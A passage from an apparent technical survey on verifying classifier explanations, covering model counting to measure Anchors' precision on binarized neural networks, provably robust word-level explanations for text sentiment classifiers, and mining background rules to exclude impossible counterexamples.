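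The 2017 paper has a small neuron on which to try this, with two inputs, a = (1, −1), b = −0.5, α = 0.12, μ = −0.1, σ = 2 and γ = 0.1. The right side comes to −0.1 + 0.5 − 1.667 = −1.267, so the neuron outputs 1 when x₁ − x₂ ≥ −1. With inputs of −1 and 1, the difference can only be −2, 0 or 2. The condition therefore fails in one case, when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1. Reading 1 as "true", the whole neuron is

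v ↔ (x₁ ∨ not x₂).

Five real-valued constants have disappeared without any approximation.

A neuron with more inputs becomes a statement of the form "the output is 1 exactly when at least k of these n conditions hold", where each condition is an input or its negation. Logicians call this a reified cardinality constraint. Narodytska and colleagues write it with true/false variables alone by using a sequential counter, which goes through the conditions in order and adds auxiliary variables that keep a running tally, such as "at least two of the first five hold". They rearrange the output block's comparison of the two class scores in the same way.

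A plain count of solutions is accurate only if the auxiliary variables don't give some inputs more solutions than others, a condition that a search for a counterexample doesn't need. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) represents a rounded input value as a sum of true/false variables, so a value between 0 and 3 takes three of them. The value 0 then has one representation and the value 1 has three, so a plain count would give 1 three times the weight of 0. The sequential counter avoids this problem because each input determines all the auxiliary variables. As a further safeguard, a counter can count distinct settings of the input variables and ignore the rest.

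### Estimating a count with random constraints

Narodytska and colleagues used a counter called ApproxMC3, which estimates the number of solutions to a formula when there are too many to list. It adds random XOR constraints to the formula. Each constraint picks a random subset of the input variables and requires either an odd or an even number of them to be true, with equal chance. On average, half of the solutions satisfy such a constraint, so each one roughly halves the set. ApproxMC3 adds constraints until so few solutions remain that a SAT solver can list them and prove that there are no others. If 37 solutions remain after ten constraints, for example, the estimate is 37 · 2¹⁰ = 37,888.

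The halving is only approximate, so the result comes with a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The estimate C satisfies

P( #F / (1 + ε) ≤ C ≤ (1 + ε) · #F ) ≥ 1 − δ.

As with the δ in Anchors, this probability concerns only the luck of the program's own random choices.

Narodytska and colleagues kept the default settings, ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so each count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 0.8. Precision is a ratio of two counts, and one can be too high while the other is too low, so the ratio is guaranteed only to be within a factor of 1.8² = 3.24. Each count can miss its bound with probability up to 0.2, so the bound on the ratio holds with probability at least 0.6. An anchor with a true precision of 0.99 could receive an estimate of 0.31 without violating the guarantee.

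That tolerance is too wide to show any fault in Anchors, so Narodytska and colleagues rely instead on the counter's accuracy in practice. Earlier studies had observed an error of 0.037 where the guarantee allows 0.8, and their own preliminary experiments gave similar figures, including for ratios. If both counts are within a factor of 1.037, the ratio is within a factor of about 1.075, and an estimate of 0.65 means a precision between 0.60 and 0.70. This empirical argument is convincing, but because the results depend on it, they are measurements rather than proofs.

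The same settings could have supported a real guarantee. When every combination of values is valid, the number of inputs that match an anchor can be computed without a counter, by multiplying together the number of values each free feature can take. The counter could then estimate how many matching inputs receive a different prediction. If that estimate came to 35% of the matching inputs, then with probability at least 0.8 the true share would lie between 19% and 63%, and the precision would be at most 0.81, below a threshold of 0.95.

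### What the counts showed

Narodytska and colleagues used three of the datasets on which Ribeiro and colleagues had tested Anchors (*adult*, *lending* and *recidivism*). For each dataset, they trained a BNN with three internal blocks and an output block, with about 25 neurons per layer, on 80% of the data. The BNNs matched the accuracy of the boosted trees in the Anchors paper. Narodytska and colleagues ran Anchors with a threshold of 0.95 on 300 random test inputs per dataset. The average precision reported by Anchors was above 0.99.

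The last two columns of the table give the average gap between the precision that Anchors reported and the precision from the counts. The neighbourhood of an input consists of the inputs that match the anchor and differ from the original in at most half of the remaining features.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the BNN | Variables in the formula | Clauses in the formula | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, neighbourhood |
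|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lending | 0.83 | 21,000 | 80,000 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| adult | 0.82 | 50,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| recidivism | 0.63 | 75,000 | 290,000 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

Over all inputs, the anchors therefore had a precision of roughly 0.86 on *lending*, 0.65 on *adult* and 0.74 on *recidivism*. *Lending* did best, as it did with boosted trees. With boosted trees, *recidivism* had a larger share of insufficient anchors than *adult*, but here its anchors fail on a smaller share of inputs. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the two measures can rank datasets differently.

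Narodytska and colleagues expected Anchors to do better close to the original input, and it did, mostly on *adult*. But a uniform count over the neighbourhood mostly counts the inputs farthest from the original. If an anchor leaves ten features free and each has five possible values, 81% of the inputs that differ in at most five features differ in exactly five, because there are many more ways to change five features than one or two.

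### When sampling would have been enough

Narodytska and colleagues concede that nobody needs a model counter for the first of their two experiments. If every combination of values is valid, a program can estimate the precision by drawing the free features uniformly at random. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of samples N that guarantees an error of at most ±ε with probability 1 − δ:

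N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

738 samples are enough for an error of ±0.05 with 95% confidence, and 18,445 are enough for ±0.01, which is still little computation for a network of this size. Sampling needs only the model's outputs, and its guarantee is far tighter than a factor of 3.24.

They argue for using a counter because sampling breaks down when inputs must satisfy constraints. The usual method, rejection sampling, draws inputs freely and discards the invalid ones, which is hopeless if only one draw in a billion is valid. In their second experiment, with ten free features of five values each, about one random draw in thirty falls inside the neighbourhood, so sampling would have worked there too. Constraints that tie many features together are a better reason to use a counter, or one of the constrained samplers that researchers later applied to LIME.

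### Which inputs should count?

A count gives every valid input the same weight, whereas Anchors, on tables like these, samples common values more often than rare ones. The ratio that Narodytska and colleagues compute therefore equals the precision that Anchors estimates only if Anchors' distribution is uniform over the valid inputs, though they present the two as the same. As with the two precisions of "high income" in the loan model, a gap of 0.34 on *adult* could come from the choice of distribution alone, even if Anchors had perfectly estimated the precision under its own distribution.

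Some of the inputs behind that gap are strange. With no restrictions on how *adult*'s sex, marital status and relationship features combine, the count includes women listed as husbands and husbands who never married. Ribeiro and colleagues had found average precisions above 93% on held-out rows of the same three datasets, though for other models. The 2019 paper's conclusion that Anchors' estimates can be "unrealistically high" goes further than the experiment supports. The experiment does show that a reader who applies an anchor to any input that matches it, however unusual, will be wrong far more often than the reported precision suggests.

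Baluta and colleagues acknowledge that plain counting assumes a uniform distribution. They mention weighted counting as an extension, where each value of an input variable has a weight and the counter adds up the solutions' weights instead of counting the solutions. With a weight of 0.04 for a past default and 0.5 for a guarantor, a weighted count over the loan model would return the precision of 0.98 that "high income" has when defaults are rare. But weights on single values can't represent dependencies between features, such as the one between sex and relationship.

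Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, learn the distribution from the data instead. They use a probabilistic circuit, a model of how features occur together that can quickly compute the probability of any partial input or draw random completions of it. They measure an explanation by its same-decision probability (SDP), the probability that the classifier makes the same decision when the explanation's features are kept and the circuit fills in the rest. SDP is the same as precision, except that it uses the learned distribution in place of Anchors' perturbations.

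Computing the SDP exactly is intractable even for very simple models, so Wang and colleagues search for explanations with a substitute, the expected prediction EP. This is the average output of the classifier over all completions of the explanation, weighted by their probability. If the classifier decides "yes" whenever its output reaches a threshold T, and U is the highest output that any completion can produce, then

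SDP > (EP − T) / (U − T).

The average output can be high only if most completions score above the threshold T, because the rest score below T and no completion scores more than U. With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an average output of 0.9, the decision stays the same with probability above 0.8. Their program searches for the set of at most k features with the highest expected prediction.

Wang and colleagues compared their explanations with anchors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where the classifier told 3s from 5s. With a threshold of 0.95, the anchors for 50 test images had an average SDP of only 0.66. Their own explanations reached 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels. They estimated each SDP from 10,000 images drawn from the circuit. But on *adult*, the anchors reached an average of 0.98 with about two features, while explanations that force the prediction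 needed an average of 4.3 of the 11 features.

In the model counts, the precision of anchors on *adult* fell to about 0.65 when every combination counted equally, but anchors met their target when Wang and colleagues gave realistic combinations more weight. This suggests that unrealistic inputs account for much of the gap, although the comparison isn't controlled because Wang and colleagues used a different classifier, boosted trees. On MNIST, Anchors' perturbed images evidently did not represent real digits well. Wang and colleagues' figures depend on how well the circuit has learned the data, and the efficient methods they cite for computing the expected prediction cover decision trees and a few other types of model, not general neural networks.

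### Building shorter explanations from counts

Counting can also help construct an explanation. An abductive explanation often contains more features than people can take in, and some of them may be there only to exclude a few inputs. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, 2023) start from an abductive explanation and remove features one at a time as long as the precision stays at or above a threshold T. They measure precision uniformly over all inputs, as Narodytska and colleagues do.

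The procedure resembles XPlainer's deletion procedure, but its result is weaker because adding features to a set can lower its precision, whereas a set that forces a prediction still does so when features are added. In the loan model, "high income" has a precision of 0.75. Adding "no guarantor", which is also true of the applicant, lowers it to 0.5, because high-income applicants with a past default need a guarantor to be approved. Izza and colleagues call a set locally minimal if removing any one feature takes its precision below T. Removing two features together from such a set may still leave the precision at or above T.

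The order in which features are removed also matters. Izza and colleagues give an example of a decision tree with three features and T = 0.7, where the third feature alone has a precision of 14/20, which exactly meets the threshold. A run that tries to remove the third feature first ends with the other two, at a precision of 3/4. In practice the loss seems small. They cite earlier experiments on decision trees in which 99.8% of locally minimal explanations were also subset-minimal. In their own experiments on eight datasets, the locally minimal explanations were at most 0.2 features longer on average than the smallest possible ones.

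For random forests, they estimated precision by sampling. On *german*, the credit dataset on which repaired anchors had nine features, the average explanation shrank from 12.3 features to 3.2 with a threshold of 0.95. Each explanation took 5.4 seconds on average. For BNNs, they used approximate counting and a threshold of 0.99. They trained seven networks on black-and-white MNIST images, each to tell two digits apart. Abductive explanations had between 19 and 30 pixels on average, and the locally minimal ones had between 9 and 13. The locally minimal ones took longer to compute, between 28 and 345 seconds on average depending on the network, compared with about half a second for an abductive explanation. For the network that separates 0 from 8, 11 of 100 runs exceeded the ten-minute limit.

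Izza and colleagues prefer counting at high thresholds because its error is a factor rather than a fixed amount. The advantage is large for small probabilities, but near 1 the two kinds of error are almost the same. Izza and colleagues report that sampling and counting gave similar results for thresholds up to 0.97. Counting also needs a tight tolerance, because if an estimated precision of 0.99 may be off by a factor of 1.8, the true precision could be as low as 0.55.

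An abductive explanation has precision 1 under any distribution, so the shorter explanation gives up more than the last 1%. Its precision of 0.99 applies to images in which every pixel outside the explanation is black or white with equal probability, which amounts to random noise around about ten fixed pixels. On actual handwriting, the precision of those pixels may be higher or lower, and the count can't be used to determine which.

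### Exact counts and certified counts

Approximate counting leaves two kinds of doubt, about the tolerance and about bugs in the counter. An exact count removes the first. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, compile a network with binary inputs and outputs into a logical circuit designed for counting. One of their examples is a neuron that outputs 1 when

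1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52,

where A, B and C are each 0 or 1. If C is 0, either A or B is enough, and if C is 1, the neuron needs both:

(not C and (A or B)) or (C and A and B).

The two sides of the central "or" can never be true together, so their counts add. The left side has three solutions and the right side has one, so four of the eight inputs produce a 1. For the anchor "A = 1", three of the four matching inputs produce a 1, so the precision is exactly 0.75. In circuits built this way, "or" always joins cases that exclude each other, and the parts joined by "and" never share a variable, so their counts multiply. Counting then takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the same circuit works for every anchor for that network.

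Compilation is difficult because the circuit can grow exponentially. Shi and colleagues keep single neurons manageable by rounding their weights to whole numbers, and report that their method reaches networks with hundreds of input features. Narodytska and colleagues had suggested this kind of compilation as future work because they found exact counting infeasible even for small models.

Bugs are a practical concern, and Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that tools in the yearly verification competition have repeatedly returned wrong answers. They built an approximate counter for BNNs whose results come with a certificate that a separate program can check. The certificate lists the solutions that remain after random XOR constraints are added. The checker confirms that these are solutions and requires a proof that no others exist. Yang and colleagues also used a proof assistant to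 prove that the counting method meets its (ε, δ) guarantee. The certificate cannot show that the random constraints produced an accurate count, so a certified count still has a probability δ of missing its tolerance. It also doesn't cover Anchors' own search for the rule, which would need a different kind of proof.

To make certificates practical, Yang and colleagues changed how the solver represents a neuron. The translation with running tallies can produce millions of variables for a few hundred neurons, and a certificate has to record a value for each variable. Their solver instead keeps each cardinality constraint as a single constraint, an approach Jia and Rinard had introduced for BNN verification without certificates. For every neuron, the solver tracks how many conditions are true and how many are undecided. For example, a neuron x₄ might be true exactly when at least two of "x₁",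 "not x₂" and "x₃" hold. Once the solver has set x₄ to false and x₃ to true, neither of the other conditions can hold, so it can immediately set x₁ to false and x₂ to true.

Yang and colleagues tested the counter on 960 queries from Baluta and colleagues' benchmark, each of which asks how many small changes to an input alter the prediction. Baluta and colleagues had used BNNs with one to three internal layers, 50 to 200 neurons per layer and up to about 51,000 parameters. With a limit of 5,000 seconds and the same loose settings as in 2019 (ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2), Yang and colleagues obtained certified counts for 827 queries. The older translation produced 41, and the new method was 218 times faster on average on queries that both completed. Without certificates, their counter completed 868 queries, while Ganak, an exact counter, completed 424.

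The solver inside the counter can also certify proofs that no counterexample exists, which an entailment check needs. Of 125 queries with no solution, it produced checked proofs for 124, compared with 77 for a leading SAT solver on the older translation. While building the checker, Yang and colleagues found that their solver sometimes made incorrect inferences from a neuron's constraint. They say ordinary testing would have had trouble finding this bug. They did not test anchors, but the counter accepts them without modification because fixing a feature only adds a clause to the formula.

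## Text classifiers: adding words until an anchor is robust

Model counting suits BNNs because their true/false inputs have only finitely many combinations. Most neural networks that classify text take real numbers instead, so a proof has to cover a continuous region of inputs. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that explains the predictions of such networks. It uses neural network verifiers to find the smallest set of words that guarantees a prediction while every other word varies within limits. If the user supplies an anchor, the program finds the fewest words to add so that the anchor gives the same guarantee.

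The networks classify texts as positive or negative. La Malfa and colleagues trained them on three standard datasets: sentences from film reviews (SST), tweets, and longer film reviews from the website IMDB.

### Words as points

A network cannot do arithmetic on words, so it first looks up each word in an embedding, a table that assigns a list of d numbers to every word in a fixed vocabulary. This list, called the word's vector, can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. A text of l words becomes l · d numbers. La Malfa and colleagues used only five numbers per word to keep the proofs feasible, so a 25-word review has 125 inputs and a 100-word review has 500.

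The embeddings were trained on the sentiment task, which pulls words that indicate the same class closer together. Neighbouring words therefore tend to have similar sentiment, but not necessarily similar meanings.

For each word w, a perturbation set B(w) contains the vectors that may replace the vector of w. La Malfa and colleagues consider two kinds. The ε-ball contains every vector within a distance ε of the original:

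B(w) = { x : ‖x − x_w‖ ≤ ε }.

This definition comes from image recognition, where a small ε means a slight change in pixel brightness. Moving the vector of "film" by 0.05 has no such everyday meaning, and the ball may not contain any other word's vector.

The other set starts from real words. The program takes the k words closest to w and draws a box around their vectors, running from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate. Suppose an embedding has two dimensions, with "good" at (0.5, 0.6) and its neighbours "fine" at (0.2, 0.5) and "great" at (0.6, 0.9). The box then runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 0.9 in the second. It includes the corner (0.2, 0.9), which is farther from "good" than either neighbour and may correspond to no word, or to a word that isn't among the nearest k.

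*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) had already used such boxes around lists of permitted substitutes. It notes that they can be loose, especially when the word vectors are fixed in advance. The convex hull, the tightest convex shape around the points, would leave out many of the empty corners. But according to Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, the time to construct a hull around p points in m dimensions grows as p^(m/2), while all verifiers accept boxes. A hull around 15 points in five dimensions would still be quick to construct. La Malfa and colleagues saw faster verification as the main advantage of boxes. They also found k easier to interpret and tune than ε, and used boxes for most of their experiments.

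### Optimal robust explanations

For a text, a robust explanation is a set of words that guarantees the prediction no matter which vector each of the other words takes from its own perturbation set. The whole text always qualifies, because nothing is left to vary. The user assigns each word a positive cost, and an optimal robust explanation is one with the lowest total cost. If all words have the same cost, it also has the fewest words possible, so it is cardinality-minimal. The user can steer the search away from certain words, such as articles and prepositions, by giving them higher costs. An optimal explanation is always subset-minimal, since removing an unnecessary word would lower the total cost. Some papers, such as *FAME* (2026), call explanations under bounded perturbations distance-restricted.

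Abductive explanations of boosted trees hold whatever values the remaining features take. The main difference here is that the other words can vary only within limits. Without these limits, their embeddings could be vectors far from every word in the language. An extreme vector in one position can usually outweigh the rest of the text, so no word could be left out of the explanation. Even with limits, the smallest robust explanation can be the entire text, as it already is at ε = 0.1 for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings".

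A small invented classifier illustrates the search for an explanation. It gives each word a score and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. The text "this superb funny film" has a total of 4.5. The table lists the most each word can lower the total when its vector varies within its perturbation set.

| Word | Largest drop |
|---|---|
| this | 1 |
| film | 2 |
| funny | 3 |
| superb | 5 |

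An explanation is robust if changing the words outside it cannot lower the total by 4.5 or more. "Superb" has to be in every robust explanation, because changing it alone can reverse the prediction. Changing both "funny" and "film" can lower the total by 5, so at least one of them has to be in the explanation too. The two optimal explanations are "superb, funny" and "superb, film".

In a real network, the effect of one word depends on the others, so we can't check entailment by adding up a column of numbers. La Malfa and colleagues use one of two verifiers for each check. Marabou, which is based on SMT solving, uses the fact that a ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the network is linear once every neuron's case is fixed. Neurify computes bounds on the outputs with symbolic intervals. Marabou was fast on fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives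 all the outputs of the previous layer, but needed a lot of memory for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at each position in the text. Neurify handled convolutional networks better but accepts only inputs arranged as a square grid, which is awkward for text.

### Searching from counterexamples

La Malfa and colleagues adapted two existing algorithms to find optimal explanations. One collects counterexamples, as XPlainer did to find the smallest explanations of boosted trees. A hitting set is a set of words that includes at least one changed word from every counterexample so far. In each round, the verifier checks the hitting set whose words have the lowest total weight, starting with the empty set because there are no counterexamples yet. The first set to pass is optimal, since every robust explanation is a hitting set and none can have a lower total weight than the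 one checked.

Counterexamples that change many words slow the algorithm down. In the invented text, the verifier's first counterexample might change all four words, which shows only that the explanation can't be empty. The algorithm then tries "this" and gets a counterexample that changes the other three words. If the choices continue to be unlucky, the algorithm needs ten checks: the empty explanation, all four single words, four of the wrong pairs, and finally "superb, funny".

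A counterexample that changes only "superb" would have shown that the explanation must include "superb". One that changes only "funny" and "film" would have shown that it must include at least one of those two words. Given both counterexamples, the next candidate would have been optimal, and the algorithm would have finished after two checks.

La Malfa and colleagues therefore search for sparse counterexamples without using the verifier. Their program picks a few words at random and shifts their vectors with the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack that moves each number in the direction that most increases the network's error. The program keeps each shifted vector inside the perturbation set and checks whether the network's prediction changes. If it does, the program tries again with fewer words. These attacks can't prove that an explanation is robust, but each successful one produces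 a real counterexample and saves a query to the verifier.

### Searching for words that can vary together

The other algorithm looks for the words that the explanation can leave out. These form a maximum universal subset, the largest or most heavily weighted set of words that can all vary at once without changing the prediction. The remaining words form an optimal explanation, which logicians call a minimum satisfying assignment.

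The algorithm starts with every word fixed and frees one at a time. After each step, the verifier checks whether the fixed words still guarantee the prediction. If they do, the algorithm continues with the remaining words, then goes back and tries keeping the word it just freed fixed. These choices form a tree that doubles in size with every word. To avoid searching all of it, the algorithm abandons a branch once the words still available couldn't improve on the best set so far. It also runs checks to rule out words that can't join the current set.

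In the invented text, the algorithm can rule out freeing "superb" immediately. It frees "this", which can lower the total by 1, and then "film", which brings the possible drop to 3. Freeing "funny" as well would bring it to 6, so that check fails. The only larger set would contain all three words, so "this" and "film" are the most that can vary together, and "superb, funny" is an optimal explanation.

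If the user stops the hitting-set algorithm before its last check, it has no robust explanation to return. The cost of its current candidate is still useful as a lower bound on the cost of any robust explanation. The algorithm that frees words starts with a robust explanation, the whole text, and shortens it as it runs, so a user who stops it early still gets a robust explanation. For a user with limited time, this may be enough even if it has not been proved to be the shortest.

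### How long the searches took

Both algorithms can take exponential time, and their running times varied widely. The table shows five examples with ε-balls. La Malfa and colleagues stopped any search that reached two hours.

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Freeing words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.66 s | 8.67 s | 47.56 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 114.99 s | 10.49 s | 0.44 s |
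| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 79.2 s | 0.79 s |
| a tweet about a day of chores | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 1,520.80 s | 0.44 s |
| a tweet asking for a reply | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 159.11 s | 930.83 s |

Sparse attacks made the hitting-set algorithm practical for the last three texts. Even so, the algorithm that frees words was faster in three of the five cases, and in one of them it was more than 3,000 times faster. Neither algorithm is reliably better, and the length of a text is a poor predictor of how long its explanation will take to compute.

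The size of the perturbations affects running time more. La Malfa and colleagues report their running times as an average plus or minus a nearly equal number, such as 2,539.75 ± 2,539.14 seconds. These are probably the middle of the range and half its width. If so, the slowest explanation at ε = 0.01 took 16 seconds by freeing words and about two minutes with hitting sets, compared with 85 minutes and 118 minutes at ε = 0.1. For some values of ε in between, the researchers couldn't obtain an explanation before the time limit.

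The networks were small, with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters. La Malfa and colleagues explained 40 texts from each dataset, the longest of which had 100 words. They note that finding a robust explanation is arguably harder than checking robustness once, because it requires many such checks. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* still describes optimal robust explanations as difficult to compute beyond networks with tens of nonlinear activations or inputs with few dimensions. An explanation is also guaranteed to be optimal only if the verifier answers every query. If a query runs out of time, the program can keep the word, so the explanation is still robust but may be longer than necessary.

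### Extending an anchor

To repair an anchor with word set F′, La Malfa and colleagues search for the lowest-cost robust set E, with the added condition that E contains all of F′. When all words have equal cost, this yields the anchor plus the fewest possible extra words. A solution always exists, since the search can add the rest of the text if no smaller set works. Neither algorithm needs much modification, because the anchor's words stay fixed throughout.

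Suppose the anchor for the invented text is "this, superb". "Funny" and "film" are free to vary and can lower the total by 5, so the anchor isn't robust. Adding either word makes it robust, giving, for example, "this, superb, funny". No robust extension of this anchor is smaller, but it isn't an optimal explanation because "this" is unnecessary. XPlainer's repair of boosted-tree explanations would have dropped "this", since it can remove features as well as add them.

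Adding words to the whole anchor keeps everything the user has already read in the explanation but lowers coverage, so La Malfa and colleagues add as few words as possible. The number of words is only a rough guide to coverage, because two extensions of equal length can match different shares of texts. The researchers give a few examples of extended anchors but no average length, so it isn't clear how many words a repair usually adds.

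Requiring the smallest extension also makes the search exponential. A user who would accept any extension with no unnecessary added words could instead apply the deletion procedure to the words outside the anchor. For a 25-word review and a two-word anchor, this takes at most 23 checks, although some may still be slow.

### Excluding protected words

The program can also search for explanations that avoid certain words. La Malfa and colleagues use this to detect bias. They call a prediction biased if it depends on protected words, which are words that shouldn't affect it, such as the name of a film's director. They give each protected word a larger penalty than all the unprotected words together. If the robust explanation with the smallest total penalty still contains a protected word, then every robust explanation contains one.

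They prove that this happens exactly when changing the protected words alone can reverse the prediction. One check is therefore enough to decide whether a prediction is biased in this sense. The verifier fixes all the unprotected words, lets the protected ones vary, and looks for a counterexample. Searching for an optimal explanation is necessary only if the user also wants to know which other words matter.

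One text that failed the test was "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". At ε = 0.05, the smallest robust explanation contained seven of its ten words, and every robust explanation included "Derrida". This proves that a small shift in the vector for "Derrida" can reverse the prediction. It is weak evidence of prejudice about a philosopher, because a prediction close to the boundary between the classes might depend just as much on an ordinary word. For another review, which mentions Salma Hayek, the perturbation set was a box around the 375 nearest words, which are not necessarily names. A better test of bias would change only the name, replacing it with other names.

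The explanations are also useful when the network makes a mistake. One network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and its explanation showed that it had relied on "not" without recognising the double negation. Explanations for less accurate networks tended to include seemingly irrelevant words such as "film" and "and", so a robust explanation that looks odd may accurately describe a network that relies on such words.

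### High precision and low robustness

La Malfa and colleagues ran Anchors on texts from SST and Twitter and checked whether each anchor was robust. Their perturbation sets were boxes around the nearest 15 words for the fully connected networks and the nearest 25 for the convolutional ones.

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy | Average precision of anchors | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fully connected | SST | 0.89 | 0.996 | 12.5% |
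| fully connected | Twitter | 0.82 | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| convolutional | SST | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0% |
| convolutional | Twitter | 0.77 | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Anchors estimated that its rules almost never failed, with precision close to 1, but the verifiers proved only a few of them robust. The last column therefore shows that a reader can infer little about robustness from high precision. It doesn't show that Anchors failed to work as designed, because, as La Malfa and colleagues note, the method isn't designed to guarantee robustness.

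The exact percentages deserve less weight because the sample is small. With 40 texts, 12.5% is five anchors and 7.5% is three. The figure of 5.4% can't come from 40 texts, but it matches two out of 37. The sample wasn't random either, because La Malfa and colleagues deliberately included very positive and very negative texts, along with double negations and mixed opinions that networks often misclassify. They conclude that anchors for convolutional networks are even more brittle, but those networks had larger boxes, which make it harder for any anchor to be robust.

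Some of the failures are probably due more to the networks than to Anchors. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) cites findings that standard fully connected and convolutional text classifiers are so brittle to word substitutions that certifying them may be unworkable. If a network's prediction depends on nearly every word, no short rule can be robust. A fairer test of Anchors would compare each anchor with the smallest robust explanation of the same prediction. The experiments on boosted trees made this comparison possible for the *german* dataset.

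An anchor can have high precision without being robust, because precision is an average over possible texts and robustness requires the anchor to hold without exception. Suppose an anchor leaves 20 words free and each can take 15 values, which makes about 3 × 10²³ possible texts. If all are equally likely, an anchor with a precision of 0.996 can still fail on about 10²¹ of them. La Malfa and colleagues had expected high-precision anchors to be fairly robust, because the boxes are small compared with the range of changes that Anchors tries.

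La Malfa and colleagues prove that a robust explanation has a precision of exactly 1 if the distribution used to measure precision produces only inputs inside the perturbation set. Their experiment didn't meet this condition, because they measured precision with Anchors' standard perturbations for text. In these, a language model proposes words that fit the context, and the resulting perturbations reach well beyond the boxes. In "the film was good", the word "terrible" fits the context as well as "great" does, but it may lie outside the box around "good". An extended anchor can therefore be provably robust and still fail on some of the texts that Anchors samples, so a user who wants both kinds of assurance would have to measure its precision separately.

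### Counterexamples that are not texts

Even a precision of exactly 1 wouldn't show that an anchor is robust here, because Anchors only tries real words. The verifier searches the whole box, which contains infinitely many vectors, and only finitely many of them belong to words. Some of the anchors that failed may therefore be correct for every possible text that uses the neighbouring words.

Two of the same researchers, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, later made this criticism. *The King is Naked* (2021) distinguishes continuous robustness, which covers every vector in a region, from discrete robustness, which covers only the vectors of real words. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but the reverse is generally false. A small patch of misclassified vectors can stop a proof from covering a larger region, even if no word's vector lies in the patch.

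A box contains the vectors of all k neighbours, so a robust anchor guarantees the prediction for every text in which those neighbours replace the free words, in any combination. The box also contains vectors that belong to no word, and because of these the program may reject an anchor that is correct for all real texts. Similarly, the "smallest extension" is the smallest that is robust for the whole box, and adding fewer words may be enough for the neighbouring words themselves.

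La Malfa and colleagues do not report how many of the non-robust anchors fail on actual words. A simple partial test would be to replace every changed vector in each counterexample with the nearest of the k neighbours and run the network again. If the prediction still changes, the anchor fails on a readable text, though not necessarily a grammatical one. If it doesn't, the anchor might still fail on another combination of neighbours.

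ε-balls have the opposite weakness. Casadio and colleagues call the mismatch between regions of vectors and the sentences they are supposed to represent the embedding gap. In their experiments, smaller balls were easier to verify but captured fewer sentences that the network hadn't seen. In the extreme case, a network could pass verification on every ball although the balls contained no new sentence at all. A proof for an ε-ball should therefore come with evidence that the ball contains some real alternatives, whereas a box around k neighbours contains them by construction.

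Real words can also be the wrong alternatives. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note that many embeddings place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in similar contexts. Requiring an explanation to survive this substitution would be undesirable, since the prediction ought to change. Training the embedding on sentiment, as La Malfa and colleagues did, reduces this risk. The guarantee also covers only replacing words with others in the same position. If a network is robust for "the movie was good", it should give the same result for "the film was nice", but the guarantee doesn't cover "an enjoyable thriller".

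Casadio and colleagues try to build regions that better match what people write. They generate variants of a sentence with typing errors, changes of word order and paraphrases, convert each variant into a vector, and draw a box around the results. They also rotate the data so that the box fits more tightly. These boxes were easier to verify than ε-balls and captured more unseen sentences. But a language model's paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning. One chatbot rephrased a question about whether the user was talking to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which should receive a different classification.

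Casadio and colleagues convert a whole sentence into one vector, so no group of coordinates belongs to a particular word. A verifier therefore can't hold some words fixed while the others vary, and their method can't replace the boxes around single words when repairing an anchor.

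## Counterexamples that could not occur: validation with background knowledge

A box around a word contains vectors that belong to no word, and tables of personal data raise a similar problem. The model counts for the *adult* dataset included women listed as husbands. A solver may also use such a record to refute an explanation, because it treats the columns for sex and relationship as independent. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, mine rules such as "every husband is male" from the training data and stop the solver from using inputs that break them. They then count how many explanations from LIME, Anchors and SHAP, an explainer based on game theory, still fail.

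*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) had already defined explanations for cases where some inputs are impossible. It treats the classifier as undefined on those inputs, so its output there cannot count against an explanation. For example, if doctors never prescribe drugs A and B together, the explanation "drug A and not drug B" can shrink to "drug A". Gorji and Rubin assume that the constraints are already known, and their method suits only small models. Yu and colleagues extract the constraints automatically and use solvers that can handle larger models.

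### Mining rules from the training data

The program removes the class column and treats one value of one feature, such as "husband", as the class to predict. A MaxSAT solver then searches for the shortest if-then rules that predict this value and that no row of the data contradicts. The program repeats this for the other values and features. From six rows of the *adult* dataset, Yu and colleagues obtain rules such as "if husband, then married" and "if married and male, then husband".

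Differently worded rules can rule out the same cases. For example, "if married and male, then husband" and "if married and not a husband, then female" both rule out a married man who isn't a husband. The program blocks such duplicates as it runs, which saves a lot of time.

Yu and colleagues limited the rules to a length of five because longer ones rarely helped shorten an explanation. This left an average of 1,964 rules per dataset. Mining took less than 30 seconds for 59 of their 62 datasets and up to 3,000 seconds for the other three. Eclat, an established rule-mining program, failed on four datasets. It also produced more rules on the rest because it cannot express "not". If a feature has the values 0, 1 and 2, Eclat needs one rule for 1 and another for 2 instead of a single rule for "not 0".

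### One more condition in the entailment check

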